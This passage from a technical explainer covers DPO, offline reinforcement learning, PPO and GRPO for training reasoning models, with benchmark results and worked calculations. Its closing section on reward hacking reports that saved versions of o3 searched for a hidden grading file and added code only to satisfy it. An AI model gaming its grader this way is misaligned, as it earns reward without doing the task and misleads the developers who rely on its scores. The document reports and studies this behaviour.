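The next ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard description of how people choose between two options. According to it, a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ). Only the difference between the rewards matters. Both traces answer the same problem, so β · log Z(x) cancels, and this is why the two halves of a pair must share a problem. Replacing π* with the model in training, and writing y₊ for the chosen trace and y₋ for the rejected one, gives the loss for one pair:

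L = − log σ(m), where m = β · log( π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x) ) − β · log( π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x) )

The quantity m is the margin. Computing it takes four log-probabilities, two of which come from the frozen reference model, and no sampling.

Each training step raises log π(y₊) and lowers log π(y₋), with strength β · σ(−m). The factor σ(−m) is 0.5 at the start, when the model and the reference are identical, and about 0.05 once the margin m reaches 3. Pairs that the model already separates well therefore have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

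The Bradley–Terry model suits human opinions, which vary from person to person, but a verifier labels a given trace the same way every time. If the right trace wins every comparison, no finite margin between the two traces minimizes the loss, which keeps falling as long as training can widen that margin. The penalty meant to keep the model near π₀ then gives weaker protection than the derivation suggests, so how far the model moves from π₀ depends more on when the developer stops training.

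### When the right answer becomes less likely

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. With β at 0.1, these outcomes look very different, but the last three have the same loss:

| Change in log-probability of the right trace | Change for the wrong trace | Margin | Loss | Probability of the right trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | Unchanged |
| +5 | −5 | 1 | 0.31 | 148 times as high |
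| −2 | −12 | 1 | 0.31 | About one seventh as high |
| −40 | −50 | 1 | 0.31 | Practically zero |

In the third row, the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.31 and the model ranks the pair more confidently, but it has become less likely to write the right trace. The lost probability has gone to traces outside the pair. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the text that gains probability is as good as the chosen text. But in the paper's simplest experiments, which used one prompt and one-word answers, when the chosen and rejected words were similar, the words that gained the most probability were often opposite in meaning to the chosen one. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the likelihood of the chosen text also falls on test data.

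Reasoning is especially prone to the problem of DPO lowering the probability of right solutions along with wrong ones, because the two are often similar. A right and a wrong solution to the same equation may use the same symbols, intermediate results and phrases. If they begin identically, the shared opening does no harm because its log-probability cancels out of the margin. After they diverge, the same parameters still produce similar steps in both traces, so lowering the probability of a step in the wrong trace tends to lower that of its counterpart in the right one.

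A DPO step can lower the log-probability of the right trace as well as the wrong one. Let g₊ and g₋ be the gradients of the right and wrong traces' log-probabilities, meaning the directions in parameter space that raise each one fastest. A DPO step moves the parameters along g₊ − g₋, so to a first approximation the right trace's log-probability changes in proportion to g₊·g₊ − g₊·g₋, and it falls when g₊·g₋ is larger than g₊·g₊. Suppose g₊ has length 1, g₋ has length 1.5, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9. The right trace's log-probability then changes by 1 − 1.35 = −0.35 units and the wrong trace's by 1.35 − 2.25 = −0.90, so the margin between them grows by 0.55 even though both fall.

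Oh, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, measured both conditions. The updates from right and wrong traces opposed each other far more on competition mathematics than on film reviews or chatbot conversations, so the underlying gradients were more alike. On the mathematics problems, wrong traces also consistently had larger gradients than right ones.

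The loss can therefore fall even when a training run is failing. A developer should plot the log-probability of the chosen traces separately and measure accuracy on held-out problems during training.

### Remedies for pairwise training

Pang and colleagues added an SFT term on the chosen trace, which penalizes any fall in its probability:

L = L_DPO − α · log π(y₊ | x) / |y₊|

where |y₊| is the length of the trace in tokens and α, which they set to 1, controls the strength of the term. They compared one round of this training with other uses of the same data. Accuracy on GSM8K started at 55.6%. It reached 61.8% with plain DPO, 65.2% with SFT on the chosen traces alone, and 73.1% with the combined loss. Running SFT first and plain DPO afterwards gave only 60.3%, so the term has to act during the preference training. Three further rounds with newly sampled pairs brought the score to 81.6%.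 These are 2024 results on an old model, but they established that DPO could help with reasoning if something held the right answers in place.

More recent evidence for the SFT term is mixed. *GroupDPO* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with a version of DPO that uses groups of eight answers. Without the SFT term, the model averaged 38.2% on six mathematics benchmarks after 200 steps and 0% by the end of the run. With the term, it averaged 50.6% at step 500 and 46.5% at the end. However, Oh and colleagues tested the combined loss on three models and found it 2.6 points worse than plain DPO on one and about equal on the others. The term seems to help prevent collapse but not to improve accuracy reliably.

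The term's strength also depends on the length of the solution. With α at 1, it weights each token of a 200-token solution by 0.005, about the same as DPO's own weight once the margin reaches 3. For a 10,000-token trace, the weight is 0.0001. A value of α that worked on school arithmetic may therefore be much too weak for long reasoning.

Another remedy is step-level DPO, which compares single steps instead of whole solutions. The two steps in a pair continue the same correct partial solution, but one is right and the other is wrong, so training penalizes only the wrong step. Someone or something must first locate the error. Oh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on an existing set of 10,000 such pairs and averaged 44.2% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 47.9% for ordinary DPO on the model's own whole traces. They suspect that the step-level set did worse partly because other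 models wrote it. The right and wrong steps in a pair can also still share many tokens.

A developer can also choose which pairs to learn from. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) scores each pair by the strength of its correction relative to the likely instability of the update. If p is the model's current confidence that the pair is in the right order, the score is roughly (1 − p) / p, or 9 at p = 0.1 and 0.11 at p = 0.9, so the method favours pairs that the model confidently ranks in the wrong order. The correlation between early and late scores fell below 0.5 during training, so a selection made once at the start soon goes out of date. The gradient spiked in 21% of the steps that used pairs the method would skip, compared with 5% for the pairs it kept. A confident error may really be a mislabelled pair, so selecting pairs this way makes training depend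 more on the verifier's accuracy.

A longer trace can move the DPO margin more, because the log-probability of a trace is a sum over its tokens. In Tian and colleagues' data, the chosen traces were longer on average. They took a 32-billion-parameter model already trained on R1's traces and trained it once with plain DPO and once with a variant that gives less weight to tokens beyond the length of the shorter trace.

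| Benchmark | Before | Plain DPO | Length-adjusted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 75.8 | 78.5 | 77.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 64.2 | 64.2 | 67.1 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 72.8 | 59.7 | 74.5 |
| Arena-Hard (general requests) | 78.9 | 86.4 | 89.0 |
| Average length in tokens, five benchmarks | 6,273 | 7,839 | 7,445 |

Plain DPO scored best on AIME, so someone who tested only mathematics would have picked it and missed a 13-point loss in following instructions.

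### Offline reinforcement learning on scored traces

Pairs are not the only way to use wrong answers. A developer can give each trace its own weight A and minimize

L = − Σ A · log π(y | x)

Training with weights of 1 for right traces and 0 for wrong ones is the same as SFT on correct answers. Negative weights make wrong traces less likely. The weights can be verifier scores of +1 and −1, or they can come from comparing traces within each problem, as in GRPO. If two of eight traces are right, the average reward is 0.25, and subtracting it gives each right trace a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Offline, these weights stay fixed, so a model that has since learned to solve the problem 90% of the time still trains on weights based on a 25% success rate.

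Negative weights also make this training fragile. In SFT, the gradient on a token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it shrinks as training raises p towards 1. With a negative weight, training lowers p instead, and the gradient grows towards its maximum size as p approaches 0. The logarithm also has no lower limit, so the model can always reduce the loss by making a wrong trace even less likely. In online training, the model soon stops producing such a trace and it disappears from the data, whereas a fixed set includes it in every pass.

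*Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (Anand, Pachika and colleagues, 2026) shows that this training can improve a model quickly but ruin its performance if repeated too many times. The researchers used 8,321 Python programs that people had submitted for 609 programming problems, with rewards ranging from +1 for passing every test to −1 for failing to compile. They put the programs in groups of four, each with at least one success and one compile error, and normalized the programs' weights within each group. One pass through the data, which took about 17 minutes on a single GPU, raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks, from 64% to 79%, but after ten passes the model scored 0%.

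Results varied widely among the other models. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters rose from 0% to 48%, while a DeepSeek model that started at 56% barely changed. In the published examples, the smallest model repeated the question and added stray words before training, so some of its gain probably came from learning to answer with a program at all.

To diagnose the collapse, Anand and colleagues tracked the gap between the model's highest token score and its score for the token in the data. The gap started near zero, which suggests that the human programs resembled what the models would have written. It then grew, usually faster for the wrong programs. Anand and colleagues recommend stopping when this gap or the variance of the log-probabilities starts to rise. Replacing the programs with others for the same problems brought the gap back to near zero and raised the smallest model's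 score from 42% to 46% in a separate run.

### A bounded loss and an earlier brake

*PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (January 2026) describes a more stable design. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 666,000 mathematics traces from a later version of R1. They picked 6,068 hard questions, had the fine-tuned model answer each one eight times, and had Qwen3-32B judge the answers. They removed questions whose eight answers were all judged right or all judged wrong, along with right answers longer than 48,000 tokens. This left 14,512 right traces with a reward R of +1 and 15,703 wrong traces with a reward of −1.

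The loss replaces the logarithm with an average probability per token:

L = − Σ R · π̄(y | x), where π̄(y | x) = π(y | x)^(1/|y|)

The average π̄ always lies between 0 and 1, so suppressing a wrong trace can improve the objective only by a limited amount. The gradient also contains π̄ as a factor, so the gradient from a wrong trace shrinks as its average probability falls, for example from 0.9 to 0.2.

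After 800 steps (between three and four passes through the data), the model's score rose from 85.7% to 90.9% on AIME 2024 and from 84.2% to 85.6% on AIME 2025. Its answers grew by 36% and 53% respectively, and most of the improvement came on problems that needed more than 32,000 tokens of reasoning. The team interprets the longer answers as more thorough reasoning, but they also take more compute to generate. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so the gains amount to about one and a half problems on AIME 2024 and less than half a problem on AIME 2025. The evaluation shows that the offline stage helped, but it covers no other benchmark and can't establish that this stage was better than GRPO, because it includes no online run from the same starting model.

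Oh and colleagues used the same loss as a baseline and found that its brake works too late. By the time a wrong trace's probability has fallen far enough to weaken the push, the steps it shares with right traces may have fallen too. In a long run, accuracy dropped sharply at around 14,000 steps. Their remedy, Future Policy Approximation (FPA), sets the weight according to where the model seems to be heading. If z is the model's current score for a token and z₀ the reference model's score, FPA estimates the future score as

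z + λ · (z − z₀)

with λ at 1 or 2. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and training has lowered one of them from a probability of 0.8 to 0.6. With λ at 2, the forecast is about 0.17. If a wrong trace consisted of such tokens, the original loss would still weight it by 0.6, while FPA would already have cut the weight to 0.17.

The forecast turned out to be fairly accurate. Oh and colleagues took a model at 5,000 steps and measured its KL divergence from the same run's model at 20,000 steps. The divergence was 12.69 without extrapolation and 0.67 with it. For the main experiments, they sampled eight traces for each problem in the MATH training set and averaged accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks:

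| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.8 | 43.6 | 29.6 |
| SFT on right traces | 40.8 | 45.7 | 29.0 |
| DPO | 47.9 | 45.6 | 29.7 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 45.3 | 45.7 | 29.5 |
| Average-probability loss | 46.3 | 47.4 | 29.7 |
| FPA | 51.8 | 49.4 | 30.9 |

FPA kept its lead on the first model across three random seeds. In coding, its gain over the average-probability loss was smaller, at about one point. Most of its benefit comes from how it handles wrong traces. When the forecast was applied only to wrong traces, the Qwen3 model averaged 47.9%. When it was applied only to right traces, training collapsed and the average fell to 18.6%, because the method forecast that right traces would lose probability and weakened their support even more. Halving the penalty for wrong traces did not help, so the timing of the penalty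 seems to matter more than a general reduction in its size. The Llama model hardly improved with any method, so a better loss can't make every model learn much from the same kind of data.

### When the offline route makes sense

The best argument for offline reinforcement learning is that it is faster and simpler to run. Generating text is often the slowest part of reinforcement learning, and *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* points out that separate machines can do all of it at full speed when they don't have to exchange weights with the trainer. Developers can use ordinary software for both generation and training. They can also reuse the data across many training runs, so to compare ten learning rates they only need to generate the traces once, and they know that every run saw the same ones. Oh and colleagues reached 73% on MATH-500 in about 3 hours, including generation, compared with about 17 hours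 for DAPO, an online method.

Negative weights can still make training on a fixed set collapse, as happened at 14,000 steps and within ten passes, so the claim that offline training is more stable needs qualifying. The PCL run avoided collapse by using a bounded loss, a learning rate at most a tenth of those Anand and colleagues recommend, and only a few passes over text the model had written itself.

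The PCL team recommends the method for models that are already strong, for instance after SFT, because the best traces in a fixed set limit what a model can learn. A strong model also needs only small changes, so its old samples remain close to what it would write now. Anand and colleagues' results suggest that weak models can also improve when the data resembles their own output, although these results come from much simpler problems.

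### DPO as preparation for online training

Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, uses DPO between SFT and online reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the chosen trace comes from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, so the pairs don't depend on a verifier. The developers filtered only the chosen traces, reasoning that a wrong answer in a rejected trace may provide a useful contrast. The full set has 200,000 prompts, and they tuned its size because stopping early mattered.

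*Olmo 3* (2025) reports a direct test of what the rejected traces contribute. A 7-billion-parameter model that had finished SFT averaged 70.3% over ten benchmarks. More SFT on the chosen traces lowered its score on every benchmark and its average to 64.5%, while DPO on the pairs raised the average to 72.9%. The developers suspect that the chosen traces were weaker than those the model had already learned from, so imitating them no longer helped. DPO can still help in that case because it needs only a useful difference between the two traces in each pair. The test doesn't show which difference mattered, since traces from a large and a small model differ in style and length as well as in correctness.

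A second experiment tested the order of the stages, with 1,000 steps of online training where it applied:

| Training | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 77.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.9 |
| SFT, then online training | 71.9 | 62.4 | 82.8 |
| SFT, then DPO, then online training | 74.1 | 64.2 | 82.3 |

DPO gave most of the improvement on AIME 2025 but slightly weakened instruction-following. Online training then recovered that loss and improved instruction-following further. The DPO model also solved more AIME problems at least once in up to 32 attempts, even though its output was less varied, so online training had more correct traces to reinforce. The scores come from single evaluation runs, so differences of about a point may be noise, but the 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar pattern. Its AIME 2025 score rose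 from 66.2% after SFT to 70.7% after DPO and 72.5% after online training, and a longer online run raised it to 78.1%.

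## Training on fresh samples and their rewards: PPO and GRPO

Online training avoids the main weakness of a fixed set, whose traces and weights go out of date as the model learns. However, it requires generating text throughout training.

### One round of the loop

DeepSeek published detailed settings for R1-Zero, the model it trained with reinforcement learning alone. One round went as follows:

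1. Draw 512 problems that have a known answer or a set of tests.
2. Have the current model write 16 traces for each problem, or 8,192 in all.
3. Check each trace with a verifier and give it a reward.
4. Compare the 16 rewards for each problem to get an advantage for every trace.
5. Shuffle the traces into 16 batches of 512 and update the model once on each batch.
6. Load the new weights into the machines that generate text, and draw new problems.

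The run lasted 10,400 updates, or 650 rounds, and used about 5.3 million traces. By the last of the 16 updates in each round, the traces come from a model that is 15 updates old. PPO and GRPO both include a correction for small gaps like this. Checking answers can be slow when it means running code, so the system in *DeepSeek-R1* does it in parallel with generation.

Smaller projects use the same loop. *Apriel-Reasoner* trained a 15-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs, half generating text and half updating the weights. The selected version took about 36 hours and 683,000 traces. When training mixes several kinds of task, quick tasks finish first and become overrepresented in the data. Early in this run, function calling supplied 20.5% of the finished traces instead of the planned 10%, and logic puzzles supplied 5.7% instead of the planned 15%. Drawing more problems from whichever domain had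 fallen behind brought the shares back to within a fraction of a percentage point of the plan.

### The policy gradient and the baseline

As with rejection sampling, the gradient of the expected reward J is the average of r(y) · ∇ log π(y | x) over the model's own samples. Online methods subtract a number b, called the baseline, from the reward:

∇J = average over the model's own samples of (r(y) − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

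Subtracting b makes no difference on average, provided that b does not depend on the sampled trace, because the probabilities of all possible traces sum to 1:

Σ π · b · ∇ log π = b · Σ ∇π = b · ∇(Σ π) = b · ∇1 = 0

Subtracting b from the reward r does reduce the noise. Suppose the model already solves a problem every time and earns a reward of 1 for each correct trace. If b is 0, training raises the probability of whichever traces were sampled, so the model drifts for no reason. Setting b to 1 makes r − b zero, so these traces don't change the model. A good choice for b is the model's expected reward on that problem, and r − b is then the advantage. PPO and GRPO differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward.

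### PPO: a limited step and a learned estimate

To correct for slightly old samples, PPO uses a probability ratio for each token:

ρ = π(token | text so far) / π_old(token | text so far)

where π_old is the model that wrote the trace. For each token, PPO then maximizes

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

Here A is the advantage, and the clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. A common value of ε is 0.2, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2. At the first update ρ is 1 and the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient. If A is positive and ρ has passed 1.2, making the token more likely no longer improves the objective, so the token contributes no gradient. The same happens if A is negative and ρ has fallen below 0.8. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, the limit applies only in these two cases. A token from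 a bad trace that has become more likely, with ρ at 1.5 for example, still contributes its full gradient, which lowers its probability.

PPO trains a second model, called the value model or critic, to estimate the expected reward. The critic is usually about as large as the language model being trained, which is called the policy. Raschka, in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, counts four models when PPO is used to train on human preferences: the policy, the reward model, the critic and the reference model. GRPO with a verifier removes the reward model and the critic.

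The critic's task is hard for long reasoning. As *DeepSeek-R1* points out, a model that reflects on its work may later revise or contradict what it has written, so a partial trace says little about the final reward. PPO also has a setting, λ, that controls how much it relies on the critic. Let δₜ be the change in the critic's prediction when token t arrives, with the real reward taking the place of the prediction at the end. The advantage of token t is

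Aₜ = δₜ + λ · δₜ₊₁ + λ² · δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ at 1, the predictions in between cancel, leaving the final reward minus the critic's prediction just before token t. With λ at 0.95, the default in most open-source code, the final reward has a weight of 0.006 for a token 100 places from the end and practically none for a token 1,000 places from the end. The updates for early tokens then depend almost entirely on the critic's predictions.

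This probably explains the results DeepSeek got when it compared PPO and GRPO on the MATH benchmark with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when λ was 0.95, but nearly as well when λ was 1. GRPO's main advantages are therefore that it needs fewer computing resources and is easier to tune.

### GRPO: comparing samples for the same problem

GRPO drops the critic and estimates the expected reward from the other samples. For a group of traces that answer the same problem, the advantage of trace i is

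Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Every token in the trace gets this value, and the clipped ratio stays as in PPO.

Suppose two of eight traces are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. A right trace gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The same calculation for other groups gives:

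| Right traces out of eight | Advantage of a right trace | Advantage of a wrong trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training strongly raises the probability of a rare success and lowers that of a rare failure just as strongly. If all eight traces fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

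The mean includes the trace's own reward, which slightly breaks the rule that the baseline must not depend on the sample. RLOO, a related method, uses the mean reward of the other traces instead. In a group of eight, this change multiplies every advantage by 8/7 before any division by s, so in practice it acts like a slightly higher learning rate.

GRPO as first published also penalizes KL divergence from a reference model. R1-Zero's training used a weak penalty (β = 0.001) and replaced the reference with the current model every 400 updates. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) explains that reasoning models can be trained without the penalty because their rewards can come from a verifier that applies fixed rules. A learned reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so the policy must stay close to that text, but a rule-based verifier doesn't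 require this.

### Why the starting model must sometimes succeed

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has only about an 8% chance of at least one success in eight attempts (1 − 0.99⁸ = 0.077). At a success rate of 10%, the chance is about 57%. In a batch of 512 problems that the model solves 1% of the time, about 40 groups of eight attempts would contain a success. The other 472 would contribute nothing, though each would take just as much compute to generate. Sampling 64 traces per problem raises the chance at 1% to 47% but takes eight times the compute, and no amount of sampling helps if the success rate is zero.

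The choice of base model therefore matters a lot. When Liu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to Llama-3.2-3B, it hardly improved at mathematics. After further pre-training on mathematical text, the same model gained much more from reinforcement learning.

The prompt format also affects the model's score before training. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1% on five mathematics benchmarks when given only the question, but 7.9% with the template DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. With a suitable set of questions, training brought the model to about 40% from either starting score. The reported gain could therefore be about 32 points or about 7, depending on which prompt was used to measure the score before training.

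Developers can raise a low success rate by fine-tuning on traces first, or by giving help during training and then withdrawing it. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) tried the second approach on Q, a programming language for financial databases that rarely appears in public code. Their 7-billion-parameter model initially solved none of the test problems. GRPO raised this to only 5.0%, even with partial credit for each test passed, and mostly taught the model to write valid Q. They then placed two solved examples before some of the training prompts, at first half of them, and steadily reduced that share to zero by the end of training. The model then solved 26.3% of the test problems without any examples in the prompt. But with RLOO on five kinds of puzzle, the method produced large gains on three and lowered the score on two.

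### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero showed in January 2025 that the loop could produce a strong reasoning model without collected solutions. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been pre-trained. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to placing the reasoning between the required tags.

Single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised the final score to 86.7%. The model's traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward had no term for length. Accuracy and length both jumped at update 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the limit on trace length to 65,536 tokens, so part of the late gain came from the higher limit.

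The model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. It scored 46.6% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. R1, which went through several further stages, scored 83.3%.

*DeepSeek-R1* presents the growing use of words such as "wait" as a sign of reflection that emerged during training. To test how new this behaviour was, Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 questions from the MATH benchmark. The base model already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "Aha" and sometimes went back to check its work. Reflection was more common in R1-Zero, but it did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. DeepSeek also reports that the pre-training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers from OpenAI models. Reinforcement learning probably strengthened habits that the base model already had. It would take a different kind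 of test to show whether it also made new problems solvable.

### Corrections to GRPO

Other teams struggled to reproduce these results from the published recipe. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, ran plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B and reached 30% on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek had reported 47% for the same base model. They then added five changes in turn:

| Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
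| Ignore traces that hit the length limit | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Penalize traces gradually as they near the limit | 41 |
| Count every token in the batch equally | 42 |
| Replace groups that are all right or all wrong | 50 |

The complete method, also called DAPO, needed half as many updates as DeepSeek's run. Each score is an average over 32 attempts at every problem, which reduces random variation from sampling answers but not from training. Each change was added on top of the previous ones, so the gain attributed to each could have been different if they had been added in another order.

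DAPO's largest improvement came from replacing groups whose traces were all right or all wrong. As a model improves, it gets every attempt right on more problems, and those groups add nothing to the gradient. This leaves fewer useful problems in each batch and makes the gradient noisier. DAPO keeps drawing problems until the batch is full of groups with both right and wrong traces. Each update takes more generation, but training needs fewer updates, and the total training time hardly changed.

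The drawback of DAPO's filter is that it discards most hard problems. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 samples will be all wrong, and so discarded, 85% of the time. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty, and proposes varying the number of samples per problem instead. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps the filter but increases the advantage of the rare correct answers that pass it.

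Groups whose traces are all right or all wrong can also do harm if the reward includes anything besides correctness. Suppose all eight traces are wrong, and four of them earn a bonus of 0.01 for being short. The standard deviation is then 0.005, and dividing by it gives advantages of +1 and −1, as large as in a group where half the answers are right. The model would therefore be strongly trained to write short wrong answers. *EFRame* (2025) identifies this as a route to reward hacking and recommends a binary right-or-wrong reward where possible.

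GRPO's formula also has a problem with length, because it averages the loss over the tokens of each trace before averaging over traces. A wrong trace with an advantage of −0.58 gets a penalty of 0.00058 per token if it has 1,000 tokens, but only 0.000058 if it has 10,000. Training therefore favours long wrong answers over short wrong ones, and short right answers over long right ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found a matching effect with a simpler method, where models produced longer outputs when trained on wrong answers as well as right ones. Liu and colleagues also found the same division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although PPO's formula does not include it.

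Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO's traces kept getting longer after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO slowed this growth and made wrong answers much shorter, without lowering accuracy. DAPO addresses the same problem by averaging over all the tokens in the batch. It is unclear how much of R1-Zero's growth in length came from this fault, because the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* leaves out the division.

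Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation s, and the case for this change is weaker. In the simplest setting, the strength of the update on a problem is proportional to s under GRPO and to s² under Dr. GRPO. A problem with a 50% success rate therefore gets an update about 5 times as strong as one with a 1% success rate under GRPO, and about 25 times as strong under Dr. GRPO. The average size of GRPO's advantages is greatest when half the traces are right. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, warns that GRPO gives very easy and very hard problems larger advantages than evenly balanced ones, but this is true only of the rarer outcome in a group, such as a single success.

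*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulated training on 6,000 artificial problems and found that GRPO made relatively faster progress on the hardest ones, which a developer might well want. This effect may not matter much in practice, since Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, got similar performance whether they divided by the group's standard deviation, by the whole batch's, or not at all.

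A further correction concerns the probability ratio. GRPO gives one reward to a whole trace but clips the ratio token by token. GSPO, which the developers of *Apriel-Reasoner* chose because it gives a less noisy gradient, uses one ratio for the whole trace:

ρ_trace = ( π(y | x) / π_old(y | x) )^(1/|y|)

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If one token in a 1,000-token trace doubles in probability and the others stay the same, GRPO may clip that token, but the ratio for the whole trace is 1.0007. Without the exponent, a trace in which all 1,000 tokens became 1% more likely would have a ratio of about 21,000.

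CISPO, another alternative, limits the weight that the ratio gives to a token but never removes the token from the update, so the model can keep learning from tokens whose probability has already changed a lot.

### How gains grow with compute

Most of these methods first appeared in short runs, and a method that leads early may fall behind later. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing them over longer runs. They describe accuracy after an amount of compute C with an S-shaped curve:

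accuracy = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 30% accuracy with a ceiling of 60%, C_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. Accuracy would be 45% after 2,000 GPU-hours, 54% after 8,000 and about 58% after 32,000, so the first quadrupling of compute would add 9 points and the second about 4.

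The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. For comparison, they estimated that R1-Zero's training took 100,000 GPU-hours on an older type of GPU, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute.

Some choices raised the ceiling, while others only changed how fast the model improved. In the first set of experiments, GSPO and CISPO both reached a much higher ceiling than DAPO's loss. Leaving out groups without contrast and permanently removing problems that the model solved at least 90% of the time also raised the ceiling. Longer traces and larger batches slowed early progress but led to better final results. At a fixed batch size, results were almost the same with 8 traces per problem as with 32.

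But how much any one choice matters depends on the others. When the researchers started from their complete recipe and undid one choice at a time, most versions reached a similar ceiling. Going back to DAPO's loss mainly made training slower. The curves also show accuracy on held-out problems from the same mathematics collection as the training problems. With small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stalled while accuracy on the held-out problems was still rising, so a smooth curve doesn't guarantee improvement on other benchmarks.

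### Signs that a run is going wrong

A common failure is entropy collapse, in which the model's samples lose variety. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. With two options, it is 0.69 if they are equally likely and 0.06 if one has a probability of 99%. In their first GRPO runs, Yu and colleagues saw entropy fall quickly until the samples in some groups were almost identical. Identical samples earn the same reward, so GRPO has no reward differences within the group to learn from, and the model stops discovering alternatives.

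Clipping contributes to the collapse. With ε at 0.2, a token's probability can rise from 0.01 to about 0.012 in a round before clipping removes the token from the update, whereas a probability of 0.9 can rise to 0.999 without reaching the limit. Common choices can therefore become nearly certain while rare ones barely gain. DAPO raises the upper limit on the ratio of new to old probability from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.8. Over ten rounds at the maximum rate, a token that starts at 0.01 could reach 0.12 instead of 0.06. There is no agreed value for the limit. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, and reports that a low value cuts off the gradient for many tokens while a high one can make training unstable.

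Entropy can also be too high, in which case the model tends to produce gibberish and repeat itself. Yu and colleagues got the best results when entropy rose slowly.

Growing trace length is harder to interpret, because it can reflect either more careful reasoning or the bias in GRPO's loss. *What Broke & Why* plots length alongside accuracy on held-out problems. Plotting length separately for right and wrong answers also helps. If traces get longer and accuracy does not improve, the paper recommends switching to Dr. GRPO.

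A trace that hits the length limit counts as wrong even if its reasoning was sound, and ignoring such traces raised the score by six points in the DAPO experiments. *Apriel-Reasoner* penalizes right answers that approach the limit, and scales the penalty in proportion to how often the model solves the problem. Halfway through the penalty zone, a right answer loses 0.5 if every attempt at the problem succeeds, but 0.125 if only a quarter do. The trained model improved on its base in mathematics, science and code, with traces 30–50% shorter.

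Instability can come from the software as well as the algorithm. The programs that generate text and those that update the model do arithmetic slightly differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and the ratio departs from 1 even when the weights are identical. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, the estimated ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. In their complete recipe, the change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but still helped a larger one.

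In most of Yu and colleagues' experiments, the reward on the training problems rose steadily, but its final value often had little relation to accuracy on held-out problems.

### Rewards earned without solving the task

A model can also earn rewards in ways the developer did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek used fixed rules to score reasoning because it had seen models exploit learned reward models during long runs. It still needed a learned reward for general helpfulness in the last stage of R1's training. It used this reward only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 updates because it found that training on it for longer could lead to hacking.

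Fixed rules have loopholes too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the training of OpenAI's o3. A version of the model saved during reinforcement learning found a hidden grading file in its working environment, then added an unrelated piece of text-processing code to its answer because the file checked for that code. The researchers chose this example for illustration, but on some of their tests, saved versions of o3 looked for or read the grader in up to a third of attempts.

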